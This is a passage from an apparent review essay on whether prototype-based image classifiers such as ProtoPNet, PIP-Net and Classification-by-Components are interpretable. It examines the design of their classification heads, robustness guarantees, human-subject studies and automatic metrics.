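Unlike LVQ, an RBF head does not guarantee that the nearest prototype determines the class. Suppose an image has a similarity of 3.0 to a prototype of species A, which has a weight of 1.0, and a similarity of 1.5 to a prototype of species B, which has a weight of 2.5. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives A a score of 3.0 and B a score of 3.75, so the network predicts B, although the image is twice as similar to A's prototype. Saralajew and colleagues object that this breaks the principle that the most similar prototypes define the class. They add that scores with no upper limit are hard to interpret or compare.

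Adding similarities can also break this principle, even when every weight is 1. If species A has two prototypes with similarities of 3.0 and 0.2, and species B has two with 2.0 each, B wins by 4.0 to 3.2.

How much the weights matter depends on the network. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, they range only from 1.046 to 1.180, and ranking the six printed prototypes by points gives the same order as ranking them by similarity. The weights differ more in PIP-Net. On the bird photographs, Saralajew and colleagues found an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. PIP-Net scores the presence of each prototype from 0 to 1, so for prototypes of average weight, a blue jay prototype with a presence of 0.62 adds as many points as a green jay prototype with a presence of 1. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net overemphasises small similarities, and they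 show that weights also differ greatly between other species.

An average weight is weak evidence by itself, though, because a species with fewer prototypes may need larger weights. Three prototypes with an average weight of 14.1 could add at most 42.3 points to a species' score, and five with an average of 8.7 could add at most 43.5. Two misclassified photographs are stronger evidence. One shows a fish crow, which PIP-Net labels a common raven. The most similar prototype shows feathers and correctly indicates a crow, but a less similar prototype of a hooked beak adds more to the score because its weight is larger. The other error involves scarlet and summer tanagers, which have similar heads but differently coloured wings. The two species share a head prototype, and its larger weight for the scarlet tanager leads to the wrong answer. Saralajew and colleagues think properly constrained weights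 would probably have produced a tie. These cases show that the problem occurs, but they don't show how often it occurs.

### The scoring-sheet defence

Nauta and colleagues describe PIP-Net's head as a scoring sheet, on which each part present in the photograph adds evidence for a species. They allow no negative weights, and with the ConvNeXt backbone 99.3% of the weights are zero. On average, only about four prototypes count towards the predicted species, and about ten towards any species. Training uses $\log(s^2+1)$, where $s$ is the weighted sum, but the finished network outputs $s$. Since $\log(s^2+1)$ rises whenever $s$ does, this never changes which species scores highest.

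A sum of four products is easy to read. Students can check their exam totals even though half marks on a ten-point question count for more than full marks on a two-point question. Similarly, a user who saw PIP-Net's complete calculation for the fish crow could see that the beak matched less well than the feathers but counted for more. A caption saying that the bird is a raven because it most resembles a raven prototype would mislead the user. The rule that the closest prototype wins comes from LVQ, and Nauta and colleagues describe a different rule. The defence seems right on this point that the fault lies in how people explain the sum.

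However, the defence works only if the user sees the whole sum. When Nauta and colleagues count the prototypes in an explanation, they leave out any with a presence of 0.1 or less. At a weight of 14.1, a prototype with a presence of 0.09 still adds 1.27 points, and several of these could determine the predicted class when the top scores are close.

ProtoPNet's explanations are longer, and it is harder to know how many prototypes they should include. According to Soria and colleagues, the usual practice is to list a fixed number of top prototypes, but nobody knows in advance how many are needed to guarantee the prediction. Suppose the three printed red-bellied woodpecker scores were the highest of all 2,000. Together they contribute 16.929 points, and the reader could infer that no other prototype scores above 3.890. But ten prototypes of another species with that score and a weight of 1 would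 contribute 38.9 points. Soria and colleagues therefore add prototypes to the list one at a time until no possible scores for the remaining prototypes could change the prediction.

The same total score can mean different things for different classes. Twenty points may be nearly the maximum for one species and half the maximum for another. Nauta and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class when they tested whether PIP-Net recognises unfamiliar photographs. This is a sensible way to handle scores on different scales, but a user who sees only the total has no threshold to compare it with.

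### What "negative reasoning" means

A head can also use evidence against a species. Researchers call this negative reasoning, though Saralajew and colleagues point out that the term has no agreed meaning.

In ProtoPNet, a prototype that is present in an image lowers a class's score if its weight for that class is negative. With a weight of −0.5, a red-cockaded prototype with a similarity of 2.452 would lower the red-bellied woodpecker's score by 1.226 points. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) uses negative weights so that a match with one class lowers the scores of its competitors, and, like ProtoPNet, later shrinks them towards zero. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this shrinking can conflict with common training objectives for images with several labels, which tend to produce negative weights for the labels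 that don't apply.

Negative weights sometimes change only how the explanation looks. ProtoPNet's starting weights are 1 and −0.5. Replacing them with 1.5 and 0 would add the same amount to every species' total, so the species would rank in the same order, but the many subtractions shown to the user would disappear.

Many designers exclude negative weights. PIP-Net does so, as does *ProtoQuant* (2026), which presents its sparse, non-negative head as a way to ensure interpretability. The head in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) also has no bias, the constant that many models add to a class's score, so the score contains only supporting evidence. One version in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* connects each prototype only to its own class, partly to keep the model conceptually simple.

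In Classification-by-Components, negative reasoning means that the absence of a feature counts as evidence for a class. A birdwatcher reasons like this when she identifies a crow partly by its lack of a hooked beak. If $D$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the network detects the beak and $w$ is the weight of its absence, the crow's score gains

$$w(1-D) = w - wD$$

The right-hand side is a constant plus a negative weight on a detected feature, so the two kinds of negative reasoning are closely related. But the constant can differ between species and so affect which species scores highest.

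Chen and colleagues consider negative reasoning unintuitive, whereas Saralajew and colleagues cite psychological research on how people draw conclusions from absent data. A feature's absence is good evidence only when one would have expected to see the feature. If a branch hides the bird's beak, a birdwatcher won't conclude that the beak isn't hooked, but the formula still gives the crow nearly full credit for lacking a hooked beak.

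### The original Classification-by-Components

In *Classification-by-Components*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) based their network (CBC) on the psychologist Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by breaking them down into generic parts. CBC stores patterns called components, which, unlike most prototypes, belong to no particular class. For each class $c$ and component $k$, it learns three probabilities that add up to 1: $r^+_{c,k}$ that the component matters and must be present, $r^-_{c,k}$ that it matters and must be absent, and $r^0_{c,k}$ that it doesn't matter.

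If $D_k(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains component $k$, the class's score is

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\sum_k \left[r^+_{c,k}\,D_k(x) + r^-_{c,k}\,(1-D_k(x))\right]}{\sum_k \left(r^+_{c,k} + r^-_{c,k}\right)}$$

The numerator adds up the agreement between the image and what the class requires. The denominator is the total importance of all components, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

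In one experiment, the researchers gave the network nine components to recognise ten handwritten digits. Each component came to resemble a different digit, and none resembled a 1. The network recognised a 1 mainly by its lack of resemblance to an 8. Average accuracy was 99.32% for a version that compared images and components after a small neural network had processed them.

The denominator can make the score misleading, because multiplying all the $r^+$ and $r^-$ of a class by the same number doesn't change the score, provided they remain valid probabilities. Suppose only one component matters to a class, with $r^+ = 0.9$, and the network detects it with certainty. The score is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. If $r^+$ is only 0.001, the score is 0.001 / 0.001, which is also 1. The score then indicates full confidence even though the network gives the component a 99.9% chance of not mattering.

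The result is arguably a correct conditional probability, because it gives the chance of agreement assuming that the component matters. But a user who sees a score of 1 is unlikely to realize how doubtful that assumption is. Saralajew and colleagues add that training can reach the same score in many flawed ways and often ends in a bad one. When they trained the original CBC on handwritten digits without a neural network, it learned nearly identical requirements for 4, 5, 8 and 9, and chose among them almost at random.

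### The revised version

The revision removes the probability that a component doesn't matter. Instead, each class divides a total weight of 1 among the components:

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k b_{c,k}\left[r_{c,k}\,D_k(x) + (1-r_{c,k})(1-D_k(x))\right], \qquad \sum_k b_{c,k} = 1$$

Here $b_{c,k}$ is the component's weight, which Saralajew and colleagues call its prior, and $r_{c,k}$ is the probability that the class requires the component to be present. An irrelevant component can have a prior close to zero, but the other priors must then be larger. A component with a prior of 0.001 can add at most 0.001 to the score, so a class can no longer receive full confidence from almost no evidence.

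Take a species with two components. It requires a narrow beak ($r = 1$), with a prior of 0.6, and the absence of a broad beak ($r = 0$), with a prior of 0.4. If the network detects the narrow beak at 0.9 and the broad beak at 0.2, the score is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86$$

If it had detected the broad beak at 0.9 instead, the second term would be 0.04 and the score would be 0.58. A reader can see how much each requirement contributed and the most it could have contributed.

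However, 0.86 measures how well the photograph agrees with the species' requirements, not the probability that the bird belongs to that species. The scores of different species need not add up to 1, so a rival could score 0.84. Training permits such narrow leads because Saralajew and colleagues give the deep version no further reward once the correct species leads by 0.025. The detection values are not necessarily well-founded probabilities either, because the formula accepts any similarity measure between 0 and 1 that equals 1 for an exact match.

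The revision puts species scores on a common scale, since the total weight is the same for every species, but it doesn't restore the rule that the closest prototype determines the predicted species. A perfectly detected component with a prior of 0.2 for one species adds 0.2 to that species' score, while a component detected at only 0.5 with a prior of 0.8 for another species adds 0.4.

Giving credit for absent features also makes unfamiliar images harder to detect. In an ordinary RBF network, an image far from every centre has similarities close to zero, so no class scores highly. Saralajew and colleagues use this property to explain why prototype networks are often good at detecting unfamiliar images. In CBC, an image in which the network detects nothing still earns credit for every feature that a class requires to be absent. A blank page, for example, would earn credit as a 1 because it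 does not look like an 8.

### Why the revised head needs absent features

Counting absence complicates the explanation, but if a network keeps the common scale and counts only the presence of components, two classes can tie. Saralajew and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two species share several features and species A has one more. If they share four, a perfect photograph of A shows all five of A's features, so A scores 1. It also shows all four of species B's features, so B scores 1 too, however it divides its weight among them. If B can instead count the absence of the fifth feature with a weight of 0.2, its score for this photograph falls to 0.8.

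A head without a common scale can also use uneven weights to separate the species without negative reasoning. Suppose each of the four shared features adds 9 points for A and 10 for B, and the fifth adds 10 for A. A photograph of A then scores 46 for A and 40 for B, while a photograph of B scores 36 for A and 40 for B. This may be part of the reason PIP-Net's weights are so uneven.

The measured accuracies fit this account. Saralajew and colleagues kept PIP-Net's ConvNeXt backbone, replaced only its head, and tested the result on photographs of birds, cars and pets.

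| Network | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 88.9% | 87.2% |
| ProtoViT | 85.8% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Revised CBC | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Revised CBC without negative reasoning | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |

With the common scale but no negative reasoning, accuracy on birds falls to 28.6%. Saralajew and colleagues attribute CBC's advantage over PIP-Net to negative reasoning. The last row shows that CBC's head depends on negative reasoning, but PIP-Net reaches 84.3% with neither negative reasoning nor a common scale, so a head can be accurate without it. CBC's lead on birds shrinks from 3.5 to 1.3 percentage points with a ResNet-50 backbone, which rarely uses negative reasoning.

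### What a readable head requires

Saralajew and colleagues say that a head must be "well-designed" and appropriately constrained. One example they give is LucidPPN's head, which averages a species' scores.

To follow the final scoring step, readers need to see every term that could change the result, or have a guarantee that the omitted terms could not change it. Scores for different classes should be on the same scale. Each weight needs a meaning that can be stated in words, including what happens when a feature is absent. The explanation also has to describe the rule the head uses. If the head computes a sum, the explanation must not claim that the closest prototype alone determined the result.

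| Head | Weights | Possible class scores | Effect of an absent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Learned, can be negative | No fixed limit | Adds little or nothing |
| PIP-Net | Learned, never negative | From 0 to a maximum that differs by class | Adds little or nothing |
| LucidPPN | Equal | From 0 to 1 | Adds little or nothing |
| Revised CBC | Learned, add up to 1 | From 0 to 1 | Can add evidence |

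CBC's weights share a common scale, but the list of them is long. With the ConvNeXt backbone, CBC has 768 components, each of which can count by its presence or its absence, so every species has 1,536 weights. The training method makes these weights positive, so although most may become tiny, none is exactly zero. Because of the common scale, a reader can shorten the list and still limit the error: if the weights kept add up to 0.97, the omitted terms can add at most 0.03. PIP-Net's list is shorter, but its weights do not provide such a limit.

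### The shallow version

Without a backbone, CBC compares images directly with components that are also images, so users can look at both. Saralajew and colleagues call this version inherently interpretable, in line with their three conditions for shallow networks. In one experiment, they used small patches as components and allowed two sets of requirements for each digit. For the digit 7, one set required an upper right corner and the absence of circles, which helps to rule out a 9. The other required a bar across the middle. The network had learned both the American and European ways of writing a 7, which anyone can check from the pictures.

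They also prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a correct classification. The argument is simplest with positive reasoning only and detection values of $\exp(-d/\sigma)$, with the same $\sigma$ for every component. Noise of length $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$ changes every distance by at most that length. It can therefore divide the correct class's score $p_y$ by at most $e^{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert/\sigma}$ and multiply a rival's score $p_{c'}$ by at most the same factor. The correct class stays ahead as long as

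$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_y}{p_{c'}}$$

With $\sigma = 3$ and scores of 0.8 and 0.4, no noise shorter than about 1.04 can change the answer. The full theorem allows for negative reasoning and different values of $\sigma$, and other versions cover squared distances and other distance measures.

The table shows results for handwritten digits with squared distances. The middle column gives the share of digits still classified correctly under a strong attack with noise of length up to 1. The last column gives the share for which the proof guarantees a correct answer.

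| Shallow model | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern LVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| RBF network | 92.2% | 61.9% | Not available |
| Original CBC | 81.8% | 62.0% | Not available |
| RBF network with weights that add up to 1 | 77.3% | 57.7% | 0.7% |
| Revised CBC | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Revised CBC trained for robustness | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |

The unconstrained RBF network is the most accurate here, nearly five percentage points ahead of the model with the more readable head. A more flexible distance, which treats small distortions of a component as the same pattern, raises CBC's accuracy to 95.9%, but also raises the RBF network's to 97.8%. The guarantees cover few digits for the ordinary revised CBC, although it withstands the actual attack better than any other model in the table. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the weak guarantees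 to cautious estimates in the proof. With unsquared distances, the version trained for robustness reaches 35.0%, slightly more than LVQ's 32.4%.

### The deep version

With a backbone, the theorem still holds, but only for changes in latent space, so it gives no guarantee against Hoffmann and colleagues' invisible noise. It also guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, so the components in the explanation could change even if the predicted species did not.

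Saralajew and colleagues don't claim that their deep version of CBC is fully interpretable, and their examples show why. In one, the absence of water in the background counts as evidence for a cardinal. CBC seems to have learned this because cardinals in the bird photographs often appear away from the coast. A user can read this contribution and decide whether it is a good reason. In other cases, the highlighted rectangle contains both bird and background, and the researchers often can't tell which the network used. They also can't explain why one component has a larger weight than another.

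They also applied CBC to a photograph of a fish crow, which it classified correctly. The component that contributed most to either the crow's or the raven's score counted towards the raven, and the researchers could not interpret it. They say it did not decide the result because CBC limits the total weight and uses several components.

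## Whether people understand the explanations

Saralajew and colleagues could not interpret one component of their own network, and most users know much less about such networks than they do. If "interpretable" means understandable to humans, as in Molnar's definition, then calling a network interpretable is a claim about people as well as the model, and researchers can test it on people. Most tests so far give lay people a simplified task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider less demanding than testing the intended users on their real work.

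### Three properties of a prototype network

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili test three properties separately because they consider interpretability as a whole too broad to measure. People should recognise the concept a prototype shows, which is close to Gilpin and colleagues' demand for a meaningful vocabulary. They should find the prototype similar to the image region it matches, as Hoffmann and colleagues require. They should also be able to follow the step from the matches to the predicted class, which is part of Molnar's definition.

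Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype networks with ResNet-18 backbones on photographs of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. They added ACE as a baseline. It cuts photographs into segments and groups those that a standard network represents similarly, but it doesn't classify anything. The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker first had to get seven practice items right, and two of the ten items in every batch had known answers so the researchers could exclude careless workers.

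Davoodi and colleagues tested the prototypes by showing workers two marked regions from different methods and asking them to choose the better one, both or neither. To test similarity, they showed workers two prototypes, each beside the region it had matched, and offered the same choices. In the last test, workers guessed which class the network had predicted. Davoodi and colleagues report their sample size in items, not people: 1,304 pairs of prototypes, 1,984 pairs of matches and 607 explanations of decisions.

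| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches judged similar | Decisions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |
| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% | Not applicable |

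Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes, but they judged fewer than half of each network's matches to be similar. They judged ProtoPNet's matches similar only about ten percentage points more often than pairs of segments from ACE. So people can recognize a prototype as a sensible part of a bird and still not see why the network matched it with a certain region of a new photograph.

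The 95.18% shows that a prototype marks a relevant part of the subject, but it doesn't show that anyone knows what the prototype detects. Workers had to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying that the photograph shows a bird because of this part. Any clear picture of a head passes that test. Workers didn't have to name the concept or say whether it concerned colour or shape, and the imagined claim was about birds in general, although the network has to tell 200 species apart.

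Davoodi and colleagues noticed one likely reason for the poor matches. With a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups, TesNet classified about 88% of photographs correctly, even though its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. A classifier can be right as long as a photograph is closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it is far from all of them.

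Some of the mismatch may also come from the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's rectangle with an outline of the most active area, because the rectangle sometimes covered parts of the bird when the network had responded to the background. But the outline is based on the same kind of heat map that Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable, so workers may sometimes have compared regions that the network had not compared.

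### Guessing the network's decision

In the test of decisions, workers had to work out which class the network had chosen. They saw the ten prototypes with the highest scores, the regions these matched, a number identifying each prototype's class, and a confidence for each match, scaled so that the best match had 100%. They succeeded for 96.01% of ProtoPNet's explanations, which seems to be strong evidence that people understand its decisions.

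However, workers could have done well without looking at the photographs. The instructions told them that the network decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If seven of the ten prototypes have the number 12, with high confidences, the answer is almost certainly 12. The test therefore shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but it gives little evidence of whether they understand the comparisons that go into it. Workers did much worse in Pach and colleagues' study, which showed them prototypes without scores.

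The selection of photographs also helped. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the network would have chosen the same class from its top ten prototypes alone. That's reasonable, since nobody can read 2,000 prototypes, but it leaves out the decisions that are hardest to explain. For ProtoPool, only 12% of bird classifications stayed the same with ten prototypes, and only 39% with 100 of its 202. Each of its prototypes also belongs to several classes, which is probably why workers correctly guessed fewer than half of its decisions.

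### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice when a network is wrong. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 in total. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they tested GradCAM, which draws heat maps post hoc, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions and shows it as a heat map. They hid the species names so that workers would have to rely on the explanations.

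In the agreement task, workers saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought correct, so that guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results for birds, with the last column covering only photographs that the network had classified correctly:

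| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. To see how little a convincing explanation is worth, suppose that a network classifies 80% of birds correctly. If a user finds ProtoPNet's explanation convincing, the probability that the prediction is right becomes

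$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.732}{0.8 \times 0.732 + 0.2 \times 0.536} \approx 0.845$$

The explanation has raised it from 80% to 84.5%. With ProtoTree's figures, it would rise to 80.8%.

ProtoTree did badly even though Kim and colleagues simplified it a great deal. The full tree's 511 decision nodes overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so workers only had to make the last two decisions. The comparisons with prototypes seem a more likely cause than the tree structure, because workers answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. Workers' own ratings of similarity had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), and Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either.

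People picked the correct class most often with GradCAM, a post hoc method. This weakens the case for interpretability by design, but the comparison is rough because the tasks looked quite different for each method. Davoodi and colleagues add that HIVE used ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles and hid its similarity scores, which the network's decision depends on. Kim and colleagues had left out most of the technical details because ProtoPNet's full explanation was too complex, with ten prototypes and their source photographs, heat maps, scores and weights. The full explanation is too much for most people, but shortening it omits part of the reasoning.

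Understanding a decision is also different from knowing whether it is right. An engineer might understand exactly why a network chose "common raven" and still not know enough about birds to see that the choice was wrong. HIVE's workers were not bird experts, so their errors don't show directly that ProtoPNet fails Molnar's definition. But the errors weaken one of Saralajew and colleagues' reasons for wanting interpretable models, which is that users can tell whether to trust them.

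### Why approval is weak evidence

Kim and colleagues attribute the trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Prototype networks leave room for this bias because they present two regions as alike and users must find the likeness themselves, as with the eye and the headlight in Baniecki and Biecek's car experiment. Elhadri and colleagues point out that rectangular patches increase the risk because each covers several visual concepts. In one example, ProtoPNet's prototypes for housing prices show large pieces of a neighbourhood. A user who knows that the neighbourhood is expensive can choose whichever element seems to explain the price.

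HIVE's distinction task reduces this bias by showing people four explanations that support different answers, which cannot all be right. Users of a prototype network usually see only one explanation for each prediction, as do readers of a paper that prints a few well-chosen examples, so they have nothing to compare it with.

People are not good at judging their own understanding either. On a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good, HIVE's workers rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 after reading about it and 3.8 after doing the task. The rating fell to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done. They still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to prefer it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as driving.

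Approval is even weaker evidence of understanding if designers train for it. According to Elhadri and colleagues, the method in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* learns people's preferences from their feedback, then uses them to reweight, replace and retrain prototypes. This may remove prototypes that show only background. But the training aims for prototypes that people like, so if people do like the new ones better, someone would still have to test whether they understand the network better. Gilpin and colleagues' warning about persuasive systems applies here.

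### What experts say about a bird

Pictures can also fail as explanations because they lack words. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, interviewed experts and found that they do more than point at regions of an image. One birdwatcher identified a Bell's vireo by its faint spectacles and weak wing bars, and explained how it differs from the gray vireo, the species he thought easiest to confuse with it. The paper criticises heat maps for showing where to look but not what to look for. It did not study prototype networks, but ProtoPNet's display has much the same gap, since it adds a second picture but no words.

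In one experiment, 21 expert birdwatchers rated annotated photographs from 1 to 7 on whether they would recommend the explanation for identifying the bird. Labelled arrows, like those in field guides, received a median of 6.5, and heat maps a median of 2. The second experiment is better evidence because it measured learning rather than approval. Pazzani and colleagues had 336 students, none of them expert birdwatchers, practise telling apart pairs of similar species until they got nine out of ten photographs right. Students who saw labelled arrows needed significantly fewer attempts. Those who saw heat maps did no better than those who saw no explanation, although the researchers had drawn the heat maps by hand to highlight the right features.

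But the students were learning about birds, not about a network, and the two aims can conflict. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting values. Each relied on just one of the two marks that birdwatchers use to recognise a certain species. Pazzani and colleagues would show users both marks, because many users care more about the bird than about the network. This would teach users about the bird but misrepresent how the network recognised it. Testing whether explanations teach people about birds therefore can't replace testing whether people understand the model.

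### Consistency and stability scores

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, prefer not to use human judges, whose answers they consider subjective and laborious to collect. Collecting answers need not be expensive, as one of Kim and colleagues' studies with 50 workers cost $70. Huang, Xue and colleagues instead propose two scores that use the body parts marked in the bird photographs.

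To calculate them, they place a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point where a prototype's enlarged similarity map is highest and note which of the 15 marked parts lie inside. For each prototype $j$ and part $i$, let $a_{j,i}$ be the fraction of test photographs of the prototype's species in which the part falls inside the box. The consistency score of a network with $M$ prototypes is

$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} 1\!\left[\max_i a_{j,i} \ge 0.8\right]$$

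The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If a species has 30 test photographs, the prototype is consistent when any one part, such as the beak, lies in the box in at least 24 of them. The stability score is the average share of photographs in which exactly the same parts lie inside the box before and after the researchers add random noise.

The table gives the range of both scores, in percent, across five backbones:

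| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of ProtoPNet's prototypes are not interpretable, because they don't represent the same part in different photographs. This is a real problem that can't be seen in a single picture. Davoodi and colleagues' workers found 89.56% of ProtoTree's prototypes acceptable, but at most 21.5% were consistent. Both figures can be right, because the workers judged one training image at a time, while the consistency score is based on many test photographs. ProtoTree's score may be low partly because the box depends on the enlarged map and may be in the wrong place.

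The consistency score requires only that one body part keeps appearing in the prototype's box. The box covers about a tenth of the photograph, so a prototype that responds to anything near the head can count as consistent. The stability score is very strict when the box is on the body, since a single part slipping over the edge counts as a change, but very lenient when the box is on the background. A prototype that always pointed at the sky would count as perfectly stable, because its box would contain no body parts before or after the noise was added.

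Neither score measures whether the network uses the prototypes for its decisions. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) derives prototypes from ordinary networks after training, and reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points above those of earlier prototype networks on four backbones. High scores therefore do not show that a model is interpretable by design. They also do not show that people understand the explanations because, like Nauta and colleagues' purity measure, they do not identify which feature of a body part a prototype detects.

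### Twenty-two metrics and no people

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller apply 22 automatic metrics, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The metrics measure whether the pictures include all relevant pixels, whether prototypes withstand small changes to an image, how much prototypes differ from one another, how well they fit the parts of an object, and how many of them the network uses.

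PIP-Net does best overall, and Schlinge and colleagues call it the most interpretable of the three. On the bird photographs, an average of 68 of its prototypes reach at least a tenth of the highest similarity score in a given image, compared with 168 for ProtoPool and 1,348 for ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's high count does not by itself rule out an explanation with ten prototypes, because it ignores the weights given to the similarity scores. In the same networks, 99.3% of ProtoPNet's weights are zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per species that can affect its total. PIP-Net's prototypes also withstand changes in brightness, colour and compression best, as expected, since its training directly rewards this.

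Schlinge and colleagues find low consistency in all three networks, but they changed Huang and colleagues' definition, which uses the body part that appears most often, to an average over parts. If the average includes all 15 parts, as their formula suggests, a prototype that always landed only on the beak would score about 7% (1 in 15), while a box around the whole bird would score 100%. A low score is therefore hard to interpret.

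Their inspection of the pictures may be more informative than the metric. They could often guess a prototype's concept from one photograph, but the guess often failed when they compared the photograph with the prototype's own source image, because the prototype seemed to combine several concepts. This also happened with PIP-Net, and it is another reason to be cautious about the high approval of single prototypes in Davoodi and colleagues' first test.

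All the networks in this comparison were less accurate than in their original papers, partly because Schlinge and colleagues used the same settings for each. PIP-Net, for example, had a grid of 7 by 7 positions instead of 28 by 28. More importantly, none of the 22 metrics involves a person. Kim and colleagues compared three automatic metrics for GradCAM's heat maps with their workers' answers and found almost no relationship. Until someone makes the same check for prototype metrics, there is no good reason to assume they do better.

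*Tell me why* (2025) improves on some of these measurements. It computes the consistency and stability scores on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts have exact labels, and adds a score for how much of a prediction the displayed prototypes account for. By this measure, the three prototypes that Chen and colleagues print for the red-bellied woodpecker would account for about 52% of that class's total score, so a user given this figure would know how much the explanation leaves out.

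There are so many tests that designers can choose the one that suits their network. ProtoTree does very well on one of Davoodi and colleagues' tests, poorly on another, and worst of all on Huang and colleagues' scores. Elhadri and colleagues list the lack of standardised evaluation among the open problems of prototype networks. Of the 53 papers they surveyed, 45 propose or apply methods and only three are analyses. They call for shared benchmarks with artificial and real data, and for both general and field-specific measures.

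### Prototypes for one user

Anyone designing a shared benchmark would still have to decide whose understanding it should measure. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) treat the consistency of a prototype in real photographs as subjective. A prototype that responds to both throats and heads might seem like one concept to a beginner and two to an ornithologist. Their method, YoursProtoP, lets the user decide whether such a prototype is one concept or two.

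The method starts from a trained PIP-Net. A user who finds a prototype inconsistent sorts some of its patches into two groups, A and B. The program copies the part of the network that detects the prototype and trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B, while the rest of the network stays frozen. For a patch in group A, it minimises the loss $-\log p_A$, where $p_A$ is the first copy's score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.11. Because PIP-Net's scores at each position add up to 1, raising one copy's score tends to lower the other's. Finally, the program adjusts the weights of the two new prototypes in the classification head. Michalski and colleagues tested the method on artificial birds and, with users, on photographs of birds, cars and pets. They report that it makes prototypes more consistent without reducing accuracy.

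To save users from inspecting hundreds of prototypes, the program suggests splitting those whose patches form separate groups in latent space. This method will miss some of the worst cases. If the backbone has placed suns and dogs close together, as in Nauta and colleagues' example, their patches form a single group and the program won't suggest splitting the prototype. Sorting the patches also doesn't reveal which feature the network uses.

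Even so, YoursProtoP accounts for differences between people, which most tests of prototype networks leave out. Davoodi and colleagues average over anonymous workers, and Huang and colleagues use one fixed list of body parts, so both produce a single figure for each network. With YoursProtoP, two people who sort the same patches differently end up with different networks, and each may find the other's prototypes confusing.

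## When each label is fair: interpretable, partially interpretable, misleading, not interpretable

Saralajew and colleagues consider "interpretable" a misleading name for a deep prototype network and would accept "partially interpretable" at most. Baniecki and Biecek call such networks uninterpretable, while later papers that build on ProtoPNet still call them interpretable. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about what the labels mean, so two people can accept every test result about a prototype network and still disagree about what to call it.

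### The argument for "misleading"

Saralajew and colleagues make their case in a few sentences. With the unstated step added as number 4, the argument is:

1. A model is interpretable if people can understand its behaviour and predictions.
2. A deep prototype network measures similarity in a latent space that a deep neural network produces.
3. Deep neural networks are black boxes, so nobody can say why two samples are close together or far apart in that space.
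4. The predictions depend on these distances, so people don't understand the predictions.
5. It is therefore misleading to call the network interpretable.
6. A well-designed classification head gives insight into the final step.
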